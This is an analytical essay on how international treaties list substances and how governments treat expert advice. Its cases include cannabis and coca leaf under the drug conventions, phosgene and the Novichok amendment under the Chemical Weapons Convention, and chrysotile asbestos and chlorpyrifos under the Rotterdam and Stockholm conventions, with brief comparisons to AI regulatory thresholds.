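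Many opponents worried about the message. Turkey feared that people would think cannabis was not dangerous, and Russia made a similar point on behalf of 29 states. Governments may reasonably care about public perceptions, but the test for Schedule IV is how harmful a drug is and whether it has medical value.

Some opponents disputed the evidence too. Japan wanted conclusive proof that cannabis medicines were safe and effective. Iran, an observer without a vote, pointed out that about 192 million people use cannabis. That is a good reason to take its harms seriously, but heroin's place in Schedule IV doesn't depend on how many people use it.

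Speaking for Singapore, Bhatia (2020) argued in *Reconvened 63rd Session of the Commission on Narcotic Drugs* that the votes showed there was no international consensus on WHO's advice. That was clearly true, but the 1961 convention doesn't require consensus, and cannabis was removed from Schedule IV without it.

The votes don't divide neatly into strict and liberal countries. The United States, Canada, Mexico and Uruguay supported the removal from Schedule IV but joined Russia and China in voting against the THC proposal. Hungary, Peru and Afghanistan opposed the removal but supported the THC proposal. Global Initiative, a research organisation on organised crime, points out that Hungary's vote on Schedule IV also broke with the EU's common position.

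Fear of drugs explains the vote on extracts and tinctures even less well. WHO considered this entry redundant because the convention already controls cannabis preparations in the same way as cannabis. The European Commission agreed that deleting the entry would not change the level of control. Peru still feared that traffickers could sell extracts without facing prosecution, and India, Jamaica and Thailand, which had supported removing cannabis from Schedule IV, voted to keep the entry. Governments may reject a technical change if they don't fully understand its effects, even when experts consider it a formality.

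### Why 43 states rejected a number

Cannabidiol, or CBD, is a substance in cannabis that doesn't make people high. It helps treat some severe forms of childhood epilepsy, and WHO found that it has no potential for abuse or dependence. But preparations made from the plant contain traces of THC, so WHO had to define how much THC a preparation could have without being controlled.

WHO based its proposed THC limit on an approved epilepsy medicine that contained no more than 0.15% THC and showed no sign of potential for abuse. It proposed 0.2% because some countries' laboratories would have trouble measuring THC as precisely as a 0.15% limit would require. WHO hadn't shown that a preparation with 0.3% THC was dangerous.

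The European Commission objected that the evidence did not sufficiently support the footnote's 0.2% THC limit, and that countries might calculate the percentage differently. For example, if a bottle contains one gram of cannabis extract, including five milligrams of THC, mixed with nine grams of vegetable oil, THC makes up 0.5% of the extract but only 0.05% of the bottle's contents. The footnote didn't specify which percentage counted, so one country could treat the bottle as a narcotic while another let supermarkets sell it.

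Britain also thought 0.2% was the wrong level for an international limit, and the proposal conflicted with one of its national laws. El Salvador cited complexity and a lack of scientific evidence. Kenya was one of the few countries to argue that the footnote would increase abuse.

The United States objected for a very different reason. In its explanation of vote, *CND* (2020), it accepted the scientific basis for the recommendation and agreed that CBD had shown no potential for abuse. But it argued that a footnote excluding a whole class of preparations would amend the treaty without using the amendment procedure. It also considered CBD already outside the treaties and thought each country could decide how pure a CBD preparation had to be.

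The European Commission's proposal, by contrast, treated CBD preparations as already controlled because they were extracts of cannabis. So the EU's members and the United States voted the same way while disagreeing about the existing law. Two weeks before the vote, the EU's court ruled that CBD was not a narcotic drug, in a case about a French seller of CBD cartridges for e-cigarettes, as the EU drugs agency's *Cannabidiol (CBD) is not considered a 'narcotic drug' under European law* reports. The ruling left EU governments with less need for an international exemption, though the Commission still asked WHO for a revised proposal.

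Only Australia, Canada, Ecuador, Peru, South Africa and Thailand voted for the footnote. Even Canada warned WHO against relying on footnotes and suggested that a proposal in a different form would attract more support.

The footnote failed so badly because its form gave almost everyone a reason to object. Countries that wanted strict control disliked the exemption, countries with their own limits disliked having an international one, and lawyers disliked the use of a footnote. The finding that CBD is not a drug of abuse had fairly little influence. WHO might have done better with a defensible measurement method and a legal form governments had accepted in advance.

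The EU's compute threshold for AI models also rests on thin evidence, but companies can contest the result and the European Commission can update the figure. The THC limit, by contrast, would have fully exempted any preparation below it. I suspect governments are more willing to accept an imperfect number when they can correct the mistakes it causes.

### When the experts advise against control

In 2015 China asked the commission to put the anaesthetic ketamine under the 1971 convention, because people in China and elsewhere in the region were abusing it. But WHO's expert committee had concluded in 2012 that control would make ketamine harder to obtain for emergency surgery, and it expected this to cause a public health crisis in countries with no affordable alternative.

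Doctors' associations and civil-society groups also opposed the plan. China withdrew its request for a vote once it was clear that the plan lacked support. This was a success for WHO's advice, but an acceptance rate would not include it because governments never voted.

People abuse ketamine, and a classification based only on that danger might well have put it on a schedule. But the committee also considered what would happen to patients if governments restricted it.

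Lohman and Barrett think such considerations are legitimate but criticize WHO's guidance for having no method for weighing them. WHO's documents for the committee don't assess how control would affect a medicine's price or availability. The committee did much the same with tramadol, an opioid painkiller, acknowledging significant risks but advising against international control because the drug was medically important. Egypt, Nigeria and China strongly objected, and Lohman and Barrett argue that the lack of clear criteria made the advice easier to attack.

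They propose a presumption against scheduling medicines, based on the right to health. To overcome it, a government would have to show that control had a legitimate aim and a legal basis, was likely to work, and was proportionate to the harm it would do to patients. This would force the commission to explain its decisions, but committees could still disagree about how much abuse a control would have to prevent to justify a given number of cancelled operations.

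Countries may also depart from international advice in their own laws. The International Narcotics Control Board monitors how countries apply the treaties. The Transnational Institute, a research and advocacy organisation, accuses the Board of recommending controls on medicines against WHO's advice. A country can restrict ketamine under its own laws even if the treaties don't list it. Patients in some countries may therefore lose access to a medicine even when the UN schedules follow the experts' advice.

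### Coca leaf

People in the Andes have chewed coca leaves and drunk coca tea for thousands of years. The leaf contains a small amount of cocaine, and the 1961 convention puts both the leaf and the purified drug in Schedule I. Bolivia, supported by Colombia, asked WHO to review the leaf's status.

WHO hired four teams of academics, who spent more than a year reviewing the literature on coca leaf. They found no evidence of "clinically meaningful public health harms" from using the leaf, and no significant potential for dependence or abuse. The expert committee considered their report in October 2025. It accepted that traditional use did not appear to pose a serious public health risk, but recommended keeping coca leaf in Schedule I.

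The committee relied on the second test in the 1961 convention, whether a substance is convertible into a controlled drug. Under WHO's guidance, a substance meets this test if clandestine manufacturers would find the conversion practical and profitable. Extracting cocaine from coca leaf is easy and lucrative, and the committee worried about the growth of coca cultivation and the cocaine market. WHO also argued that countries could still permit traditional uses under their own laws.

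The commission didn't vote because WHO had recommended no change. WHO writes that the commission "confirmed" the committee's conclusion in March 2026, which makes the decision sound more deliberate than it was.

Jelsma and Walsh strongly criticise the outcome in *Coca Chronicles*. They have long advocated drug policy reform and had hoped the review would remove coca leaf from the schedules, so their account of the committee's motives needs some caution. Their objections to its reasoning are easier to check.

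Jelsma and Walsh first argue that extracting cocaine from coca leaf differs from converting a precursor into a drug. A precursor such as thebaine, which comes from some poppies, must react chemically to become morphine. Coca leaf already contains cocaine, and a solvent merely separates it from the rest. WHO's own review drew this distinction. Jelsma and Walsh add that the committee had never cited ease of extraction as a reason to recommend control of other psychoactive plants, including cannabis, khat and kratom.

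WHO replied that the "spirit" of the convention was to control anything that people could easily turn into something dangerous, whatever the process. I find this fairly sensible as an approach to public health. If the concern is illegal cocaine, it hardly matters whether making it requires a chemical reaction or only a solvent. But this reasoning is a weak basis for extending a legal category that makes people liable to prosecution. A broad interpretation of the treaty should come with a proper legal explanation, and Jelsma and Walsh report that WHO gave very little.

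Their second objection seems stronger to me. Removing the leaf from Schedule I would not have legalised cocaine production. Other articles of the convention would still have required governments to license coca growing and control the trade in leaves. The committee claimed that looser controls could pose an especially serious risk to public health but, according to Jelsma and Walsh, it didn't explain which controls would disappear or how traffickers would benefit.

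They also estimate that a trafficker would need about 700,000 bags of coca tea to extract a kilogram of cocaine. The tea would cost almost $90,000 at Colombian retail prices and at least twice that in Europe, where a kilogram of cocaine sells for around $20,000 wholesale. This is a convincing argument that nobody will make cocaine from supermarket tea, but it is weaker for sacks of leaves, which would be much cheaper and easier to divert. A legal export market would therefore depend on how well governments enforced the licensing rules.

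WHO's assurance about traditional uses also has limits. Andean migrants in Europe can face prosecution for bringing home coca products, and traders who supply coca users in Chile and Argentina still have to smuggle the leaves. Bolivia protects traditional use at home through a reservation to the convention, which it obtained by leaving the convention and rejoining in 2013. The United States and several EU countries objected to that reservation, but the United States and the EU now cite national exemptions as a reason not to change the schedule.

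### Did politics act before the vote?

The commission's record of each country's vote on cannabis shows where governments departed from WHO's advice. On coca leaf, the outcome matched the experts' recommendation, so if politics affected the result, it must have done so during the review or before it.

Jelsma and Walsh think it did. Around the time the committee met, the United States said that removing the coca leaf would "only reward the narcoterrorists", and France and Peru also spoke against removal. WHO's staff chose the 14 experts and excluded anyone from the Andean region or with expertise on coca, on the grounds that they might have preconceived opinions. Representatives of the International Narcotics Control Board and the UN drugs office observed the meeting and gave legal advice. Jelsma and Walsh report that WHO refused to admit an observer with Indigenous expertise or one from the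 UN human rights office.

Still, there is a reasonable explanation that doesn't involve political pressure. The committee had reached the same conclusion for the same reason in 1992, although without a new study. It had also resisted powerful governments before, by opposing control of ketamine and tramadol and recommending that cannabis leave Schedule IV. A committee that just wanted to please governments would probably not have done that.

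The evidence is consistent with the committee having anticipated political trouble, but doesn't establish that it did. Jelsma and Walsh note that the committee did not use convertibility to recommend listing poppy straw, the dried remains of opium poppies, even though manufacturers extract morphine from it. A future review that applied the principle to poppy straw would suggest that convertibility is a genuine criterion, while the political explanation would become more likely if the committee kept applying it only to coca.

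The rules of the 1961 convention give governments more reason to apply pressure at this earlier stage. Bolivia could not ask the commission to delete coca leaf once WHO had advised against it, since the commission can only accept or reject WHO's proposals. A government that wants to keep a drug listed can therefore try to persuade the experts not to recommend a change and, if that fails, try to defeat their recommendation in the vote.

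Delay can also keep an issue from reaching a vote. In 2006, WHO proposed moving THC under the 1971 convention. The following year, the commission asked WHO for another review instead of settling the matter (UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, 2007). Formal requests to review cannabis itself began in 2009, but WHO didn't announce the review until December 2016.

### The four tests applied to drugs

For most new synthetic drugs, governments have drawn the boundary on the schedules exactly where the experts did. In the case of cannabis, WHO found that several close chemical relatives of THC do not cause similar abuse and ill effects, but wanted to list them alongside THC because laboratories struggle to tell them apart. After the 2020 votes, these less harmful substances remain in Schedule I of the 1971 convention, while THC is in Schedule II, which has looser controls.

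Governments have disputed the treaty's test of a drug's danger less than WHO's recommendations. Most governments that rejected WHO's proposed footnote on CBD didn't propose a new definition of danger, and cannabis left Schedule IV because 27 governments accepted that it no longer met the treaty's test. But the 1961 convention sets no standard for rejecting WHO's advice, so governments can refuse a recommendation because of its legal form, cost or likely effect on public opinion, and the experts can't appeal.

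Legal controls match a substance's danger less closely. Schedule I of the 1961 convention does not distinguish drugs that are harmful in themselves from substances that can be made into harmful drugs, so its general rule limits both coca tea and purified cocaine to medical and scientific use. A separate schedule for raw materials could have controlled their diversion without treating the tea as a narcotic, but the expert committee could only choose among existing schedules.

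Under the drug treaties, WHO can start a review without waiting for a government, and no single state can veto the result. Even so, cannabis did not get its first full scientific review until 57 years after it was listed, and coca leaf had gone more than 30 years without a comprehensive one. New synthetic opioids reach the schedules within months of a review because almost everyone wants them there. Removing an established drug from a schedule, or even moving it to a lighter one, takes much longer.

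## How closely do the chemical weapons schedules follow technical criteria?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, also sorts substances into schedules. A chemical's schedule matters less than a drug's, because the treaty bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not. The three schedules determine which chemicals governments must declare and inspectors can check. Governments assign a chemical to a schedule based on both how dangerous it is and how much industry needs it, so a deadly gas can be placed in the schedule with the lightest controls.

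### Danger and commercial use

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the treaty. Under the guidelines in its *Annex on Chemicals*, a chemical may belong in Schedule 1 because someone has already developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon, because it is toxic enough to serve as one, or because its structure closely resembles that of a listed chemical. But governments must also consider whether it has a peaceful use. In the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty, one criterion for Schedule 3 is that a chemical "may be produced in large commercial quantities".

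| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | BZ (an incapacitating agent), PFIB (a toxic by-product of making some plastics) | phosgene, hydrogen cyanide |
| Danger to the treaty's aims | high risk | significant risk | risk |
| Peaceful use | little or none | some, but not in large commercial quantities | possibly in large commercial quantities |
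| Limit on quantity | one tonne per country, for all Schedule 1 chemicals together | none | none |
| Yearly production that a site must declare | 100 grams for a research laboratory | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 30 tonnes |
| Routine inspections | every declared site | from ten times the declaration threshold | from 200 tonnes |

Governments must take these criteria into account, but the guidelines don't weight them, so governments can disagree about how to schedule a toxic chemical with a modest market. The European Commission's eight factors for high-risk AI left similar room for disagreement.

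### Phosgene

Phosgene, which damages the lungs, probably killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health considers it immediately dangerous to life or health at two parts per million in air, compared with ten for chlorine. Phosgene would have a strong claim to Schedule 1 on its history and toxicity alone. But chemical companies make several million tonnes of it a year, mainly to produce polyurethane foams and hard plastics, and governments put it in Schedule 3.

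According to UKNA's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), guidance from the British authority for the treaty, a site must declare in advance if it will produce more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the coming year. A plant that makes 100,000 tonnes of phosgene a year reaches that threshold in under three hours. If phosgene were in Schedule 1, the same plant would use up its country's one-tonne allowance in about five minutes.

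The Schedule 3 guidelines, which NACWC's *Annexure on Chemicals* reproduces for Indian companies, include past use as a weapon and "lethal or incapacitating toxicity" among the reasons to list a chemical. Phosgene meets both, so its placement in Schedule 3 doesn't mean that governments consider it fairly safe. The schedules sort chemicals by how governments can monitor them without shutting down an industry, so they are a poor guide to which chemicals are most toxic.

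### What the negotiators bargained over

Toxicity had a larger role in earlier drafts of the treaty. In the 1980s, negotiators at the Conference on Disarmament defined a class of "super-toxic lethal chemicals" as those with a lethal dose of at most half a milligram per kilogram of body weight in animal tests. The final treaty has no such threshold. A threshold would have been easy to check, but it wouldn't have accounted for whether a chemical is stable enough to use as a weapon or whether hospitals need it. Leaving it out also gave governments more freedom to bargain over individual chemicals.

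Negotiators also bargained over quantities. The one-tonne limit for Schedule 1 seems to go back to American and Soviet talks that ended in 1980, and there is no particular toxicological reason to prefer one tonne to half a tonne. Countries with large pharmaceutical companies wanted their laboratories to be able to make small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals, so the treaty lets a research laboratory make up to 100 grams a year without declaring it.

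The chemical industry was surprisingly cooperative. Its associations advised the negotiators, some companies opened their plants for trial inspections, and industry representatives publicly supported a ban at a conference in Canberra in 1989. The companies wanted to protect their trade secrets and keep ordinary production free of heavy controls, and mostly succeeded. Large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals do have duties under a fourth category, which NACWC calls "Other Chemical Production Facilities", but routine inspections there could not begin until the treaty's fourth year.

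Negotiators left some thresholds to be set later, including how much of a toxic Schedule 2 chemical a mixture can contain before a company must declare it. This matters to plastics makers, whose waste streams can contain PFIB, one such chemical. Governments agreed on limits only in 2009, and the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2013) incorporates their decision.

### A ban that doesn't depend on the list

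The treaty defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. A toxic chemical counts as one unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities consistent with that purpose. DOSH's *Risalah Konvensyen Pensenjataan Kimia* (2025), from Malaysia's workplace safety department, lists the permitted purposes, including industry, agriculture, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. It is a catch-all clause, which covers items by purpose or effect even if they are not on any list.

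Chlorine is the standard example. A waterworks can legally store many tonnes of it, but a cylinder of chlorine dropped from a helicopter onto a town is a chemical weapon. OPCW investigators have concluded that Syrian government forces dropped such cylinders. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, but that made no legal difference. OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) repeats the treaty's statement that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

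Listing is less important because a chemical left off the schedules is still illegal to use as a weapon, whether a government kept it off or experts overlooked it. The American state laws on frontier AI have no similar rule for dangerous models below their compute threshold.

Listing still matters because it is hard to prove what someone intends. Inspectors who find two kilograms of an unlisted nerve agent have to establish what the owner planned to do with it, whereas possessing an undeclared stock of a Schedule 1 agent is already a violation. Arms Control Today reports a similar argument from Canada's ambassador, who expected listing to strengthen the treaty by bringing new nerve agents under its declaration and verification rules.

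### How governments change a schedule

An ordinary amendment to the treaty fails if a single party votes against it. Article XV provides an easier procedure for technical and administrative changes to the annexes, including the schedules:

1. A member government sends a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General.
2. The Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's staff, evaluates the consequences within 60 days.
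3. The Executive Council, where 41 governments sit, recommends adoption or rejection within 90 days of the proposal's arrival.
4. All member governments then have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation takes effect.
5. If one objects, the annual conference of all members decides, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those voting.
6. The change binds every member 180 days after the Director-General announces it.

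One government can therefore delay a change, but it can't veto it or opt out. In 1999, members used this procedure to let laboratories receive tiny amounts of saxitoxin, a shellfish toxin in Schedule 1, for medical diagnosis without a month's notice. But nobody proposed a change to the schedules themselves until 2018, as the Dutch ambassador pointed out in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Paul van den IJssel* (2019).

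### Two proposals after Salisbury

In March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. A second exposure, in nearby Amesbury in June, killed a woman. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The agent was a Novichok, one of a class of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War, and none of the chemical weapons schedules listed it at the time.

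The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. Russia then proposed five groups of chemicals.

| | United States, Canada and the Netherlands | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 16 October 2018, two families | 29 November 2018, five groups |
| Secretariat's evaluation | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Executive Council | 14 January 2019, recommended adoption | 25 February 2019, did not recommend adoption |
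| Objection to that outcome | Russia, 9 April 2019 | Burundi, 9 April 2019 |
| Revised proposal | none | 24 September 2019, four groups |
| Conference | 27 November 2019, adopted | 27 November 2019, adopted |

In *Statement by Nicola Stewart, Deputy Permanent Representative of the United Kingdom* (2019), Britain told the Council that the Secretariat had found that the fifth group of chemicals Russia had proposed did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Britain also said that some public commentary had wrongly linked this group to the Novichoks. It said it could support the other four groups, although the first two overlapped with the joint proposal and the fourth was unrelated to the Salisbury attack.

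Stewart also warned that Russia's first two groups were too narrow and would create loopholes. The joint proposal defined each family by a common core with side chains of different lengths. If only unbranched chains are counted, one of its families has around 6,000 members, while the corresponding Russian group has six. Broad families make it harder to evade the list by slightly altering a molecule, as chemists do with drugs.

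But a family that large includes many molecules nobody has ever made. Russia's ambassador, Shulgin (2019), complained in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin* that the joint proposal's example for one family was about three times as heavy as the substance found in Salisbury, and might not exist or might not be toxic. His objection to the example is fair, but it doesn't defeat the proposal, because the guidelines allow governments to list a close structural relative that "can be expected to have" comparable properties without testing every member of a family. The sponsors may have chosen an obscure example on purpose, since Britain didn't want to spread details of the agent used in Salisbury.

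The Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus on the last day it could decide. Russia let the recommendation pass but "disassociated itself from the consensus", according to the OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-Second Meeting of the Executive Council* (2019). In April, Russia formally objected and called the proposal "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view", as Arms Control Today reports. Without that objection, the change would have taken effect around October 2019, about eight months earlier than it did.

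Russia's own proposal failed in the Council because it put all five groups into a single decision. OPCW (2019), a summary of a scientific advisers' meeting, attributes the failure to disagreement over whether the fifth group met the guidelines. Russia argued in its *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2019) that a failed vote to recommend adoption was not a recommendation to reject. That was a reasonable reading of Article XV, but it made little difference after Burundi's objection sent the proposal to the conference anyway.

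Russia consulted the three sponsors over the following months. The version of its proposal in OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) no longer contains the fifth group. Russia then suggested that the conference adopt both proposals as "a package", according to OPCW's *Note Verbale 1868 from the Permanent Representation of the Russian Federation* (2019). The conference adopted them together. No delegation asked to speak, and the room applauded, according to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019). The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020.

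### Why did the rivals agree?

Relations had not improved much since Salisbury. In 2018 a majority vote had let the OPCW identify who was behind chemical attacks. Russia was still calling that decision illegitimate in July 2019, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. On the day the conference adopted the Novichok amendment, Russia and China attacked the OPCW's draft budget.

The voting rule probably helped most. Several governments opposed the 2018 decision, so it went to a vote and passed by 82 to 24 (CBW Events). Russia could therefore expect to lose a vote on the joint proposal as well, and its own proposal would have been hard to pass with the fifth group still in it. After Russia dropped that group, the United States said it could join a consensus on the Russian proposal too (US statement in Iran Watch's *Strengthening the CWC and Raising the Cost of Non-Compliance*).

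Industry also had little to lose, because Novichoks have no known commercial use. The US Commerce Department asked chemical, biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies whether listing five of the proposed families would significantly harm their business, according to Mondaq's *Proposed Additions of Chemical Families to Schedule 1 of Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019). The answers would have been very different if the proposal had been to move phosgene, which does have commercial uses, to Schedule 1.

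Listing the Novichoks also didn't settle who had used one in Salisbury. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) mentions the poisonings but doesn't accuse Russia. Russia's fourth group shifted some attention to the West, because it contains carbamate nerve agents of a kind that US Army chemists had patented around 1980. Russia may have included them for that reason, though this is a guess based on Shulgin's complaint that the joint proposal left out chemicals that Western countries had researched and patented.

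### What the amendment left out

The amendment added four entries for toxic chemicals to Schedule 1 but none for precursors, the ingredients used to make them. The four precursor entries in Schedule 1 are all for older nerve agents. Governments therefore have to declare a finished Novichok, but not necessarily its most important ingredients. The fifth group of chemicals that Russia proposed is still unlisted, though the general purpose criterion bans its use as a weapon.

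The general purpose criterion also has a gap, because law enforcement is a permitted purpose and the treaty doesn't define it. In 2002, Russian forces used an aerosol anaesthetic to end a hostage siege in a Moscow theatre, and more than 120 hostages died. CBW Events explains that negotiators needed ambiguous terms like this one to reach consensus. In 2021, members voted to treat the use of such aerosols as inconsistent with law enforcement, but didn't add the chemicals to a schedule.

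### How the schedules do on the four tests

In 2019, governments listed the groups of chemicals that the Secretariat thought met the criteria and left out the one it thought did not. This is only one case, and it was an easy one because no industry depended on the chemicals. The original schedules can't be checked in the same way because there was no independent expert list to compare them with.

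The criterion also survived the amendment, since both sides argued about whether the chemicals met the guidelines. But the guidelines were themselves negotiated, and they include commercial use as a factor. An expert could apply them perfectly and still put phosgene in the schedule with the weakest controls. The controls on phosgene therefore reflect its usefulness to industry more than its danger, although using it as a weapon is banned as strictly as using sarin.

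Revision of the schedules works well only after a government proposes a change. Neither the Secretariat nor the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board can do so, whereas WHO can begin a drug review by itself. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet programme, described the Novichoks in a book in 2008. Five years later, the board reported that it had too little information to comment on whether they existed. No government proposed listing them until October 2018, seven months after the attack in Salisbury. The conference adopted the proposal a little over 13 months later, despite Russia's objection.

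## What happens to expert listings of pesticides, pollutants and wildlife?

Governments can outvote an objector when they schedule a drug or a weapons chemical, but any member can block a listing under the Rotterdam Convention, which covers trade in hazardous chemicals. The Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants and CITES, the treaty on wildlife trade, allow votes but give the losing side a way to avoid the restrictions. Stockholm mainly uses exemptions, while CITES uses reservations.

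| | Rotterdam | Stockholm | CITES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | two countries in different regions have banned or severely restricted the chemical after evaluating its risks | the chemical persists, builds up in living things, travels far and does harm | trade affects a species threatened with extinction (Appendix I), or could make it so (Appendix II) |
| Expert advice | Chemical Review Committee | Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee | several bodies, including a UN panel for commercially fished species |
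| Decision | consensus | consensus, or three quarters of those voting as a last resort | two thirds of those voting |
| Effect of listing | information, and trade only with the importing country's consent | elimination or restriction | ban on commercial trade (Appendix I) or permits (Appendix II) |
| Way out for an objector | block the listing | exemption or opt-out | reservation |

### A list that bans nothing

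A Rotterdam listing starts when countries notify the treaty's secretariat that they have banned or severely restricted a chemical. The review committee checks whether each country acted to protect health or the environment, and whether it based its decision on scientific data and on how people there used the chemical. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service on environmental talks, the committee recommends listing and drafts a guidance document for governments if two notifications from different regions pass. Developing countries can also propose listing a pesticide formulation that has caused problems locally.

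These criteria mostly test the quality of national decisions. The committee doesn't rank chemicals by danger, as IARC's groups are often thought to do, and it doesn't recommend a ban. After a listing, each member announces whether it accepts imports, and exporting countries must make their companies comply with that decision. Anyone may still produce and use the chemical where national law allows it. The Council of the European Union (2017) stated that European companies still exported some listed chemicals.

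### Chrysotile asbestos

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is a mineral fibre that manufacturers mix into cement roofing and pipes. IARC classifies every form of asbestos as carcinogenic to humans (Group 1). The Rotterdam Convention's review committee found that chrysotile met the treaty's criteria for listing, and the conference of member governments agreed in 2006. But the conference has not listed chrysotile, because a few governments have objected every time.

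| Meeting | Governments that objected |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Canada, India, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Peru, Russia, Ukraine |
| 2011 | Canada, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Vietnam |
| 2025 | Belarus, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Russia |

The names for 2011 came from a UN spokesman, according to Insurance Journal (2011), and there may have been others. Canada's last asbestos mines stopped production that year, and its government dropped its opposition in 2012. The Irish Times' *Alarm as some nations block move on asbestos* lists seven objectors at a later meeting, and Canada is not among them. Iran also changed sides and supported the listing in 2025. The criteria stayed the same throughout, so changes in national interest are more likely than a new reading of the evidence to explain the reversals, at least for Canada.

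*BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025) records the arguments about listing chrysotile on 7 May 2025. Russia and Kyrgyzstan claimed there was no evidence that chrysotile is harmful. Kazakhstan called the evidence for listing insufficient, and Zimbabwe wanted to wait for new evidence. Belarus, India, Kyrgyzstan and Laos said chrysotile was important to their economies. A trade union alliance from the industry argued that workers know how to use chrysotile safely.

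The first claim contradicts IARC's classification, and Kazakhstan's is hard to reconcile with the conference's finding that chrysotile meets the listing criteria. The economic argument is at least candid, but a Rotterdam listing doesn't require any mine to close. The argument about safe use supports listing chrysotile, because the treaty's purpose is to inform importers about a chemical's dangers and how to handle it.

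Producers may still have good reason to expect lost sales, because a buyer who receives an official warning may choose another roofing material and some governments may refuse imports. Some unions and the Swiss labour organisation Solidar Suisse suggested that the industry cites the failure to list chrysotile as a sign that the material is safe.

Pesticide exporters have a stronger version of the same concern. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization treats pesticides on the Rotterdam list as highly hazardous, and a global framework aims to end the use of such pesticides in agriculture by 2035. Argentina complained that private certification schemes treat a listing as a ban, which keeps its farmers out of some markets. Observers replied that the certifiers had designated many of these pesticides as hazardous before the treaty listed them, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary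 report, 28 April* (2025). Argentina may therefore be blaming the treaty for a loss that would happen anyway, but its complaint shows that a government can expect a listing to harm its trade more than the treaty's text suggests.

### Seven votes short

Supporters of more listings have twice tried to get around the consensus rule. In 2016, twelve African countries proposed letting three quarters of those voting list a chemical. The International Chrysotile Association lobbied against the proposal, according to ITUC, an international trade union federation. The Rotterdam Convention's *Proposed amendments* records that the sponsors withdrew it in 2019.

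In 2022, Switzerland, Australia and Mali proposed another plan, a new Annex VIII for chemicals that the experts had recommended but the conference had failed to list. Mali later withdrew its support. According to the sponsors' 2023 brochure on amending the Rotterdam Convention, the annex would take effect once three quarters of the treaty's members had ratified it. The ratifying members could then add chemicals by a three-quarters vote, and only they would have the new duties.

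The treaty requires consensus to list a chemical but allows amendments to its own text by a three-quarters vote. When Nigeria called for such a vote on 12 May 2023, Russia twice challenged the decision to hold it and lost both times. The amendment then received 92 of 132 votes, or 70%, short of the 99 it needed.

Opponents argued that two lists would be confusing and that the sponsors had changed the text too late. China argued that the proposal was in effect an amendment to the existing list, which requires consensus. India pointed out that the 40 countries voting against it had more than half the world's population (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 May 2023* (2023) gives both sides). The population argument is a fair objection to a rule that would let many small countries bind a few large ones, but it is much weaker against an annex that would bind only the countries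 that ratified it.

In 2025, Kazakhstan proposed a different way to end the deadlock, under which the conference could drop an item from its agenda after failing to settle it at three meetings. This would have let opponents of listing chrysotile block it permanently by objecting three times. Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal after a debate.

Governments listed two of the ten chemicals considered at the 2025 conference, compared with one of seven in 2023. These rates make the treaty look worse than it is, because blocked chemicals return to the agenda at every meeting while listed ones leave it. Governments accepted three of the 11 different proposals considered across both meetings. More than 50 chemicals are already on the list.

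The two successful listings in 2025 were the pesticides carbosulfan and fenthion. Countries that used them had previously blocked both, and some African governments relied on fenthion to control quelea, small birds that eat grain crops. One observer wondered whether technical help with other ways to control the birds had changed those governments' minds. Countries that produce the chemicals blocked nearly all the other listings that failed, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. An affordable alternative gives countries that use a chemical little reason to keep objecting, but it threatens the countries that produce it.

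Chrysotile is due back on the agenda in Panama in April 2027, more than 20 years after governments agreed that it met the criteria.

### Chlorpyrifos and its exemptions

The Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants has a screening test that is much closer to a measurement. A chemical counts as persistent if half of it remains after two months in water or six months in soil or sediment. It counts as accumulating in living things if its concentration in aquatic animals is more than 5,000 times that in the surrounding water. A half-life of more than two days in air can count as evidence of long-range travel. The committee can accept other evidence on each of these points, and it also needs evidence that the chemical may harm people or the environment.

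If a chemical passes, the committee considers whether its long-range transport is likely to cause enough harm to justify global action. The committee then reviews possible controls, including their costs and the available alternatives, and can recommend exemptions for uses where the chemical cannot yet be replaced. Scientific advice under this treaty therefore already takes into account some of the trade-offs that governments would otherwise raise.

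Chlorpyrifos is an insecticide used on many crops. Studies have linked long-term exposure to impaired brain development in children. The EU proposed it for listing in 2021, and the committee recommended elimination in 2024, with some exemptions. The campaign network IPEN (2025) wanted no exemptions, pointing out that more than 50 countries had already banned chlorpyrifos fully or partly.

At the conference in Geneva in April 2025, governments quickly agreed that they did not want a general exemption for farming. They then asked for many specific ones, mostly for a named pest on a named crop. The number of exemptions rose from seven to 22 during the negotiations, according to Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention*. The official decision groups them under five headings (crop and pest combinations, leaf-cutting ants,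 locusts, ticks in cattle, and wood-boring insects and termites in building foundations), so counting only the headings understates the number of exemptions.

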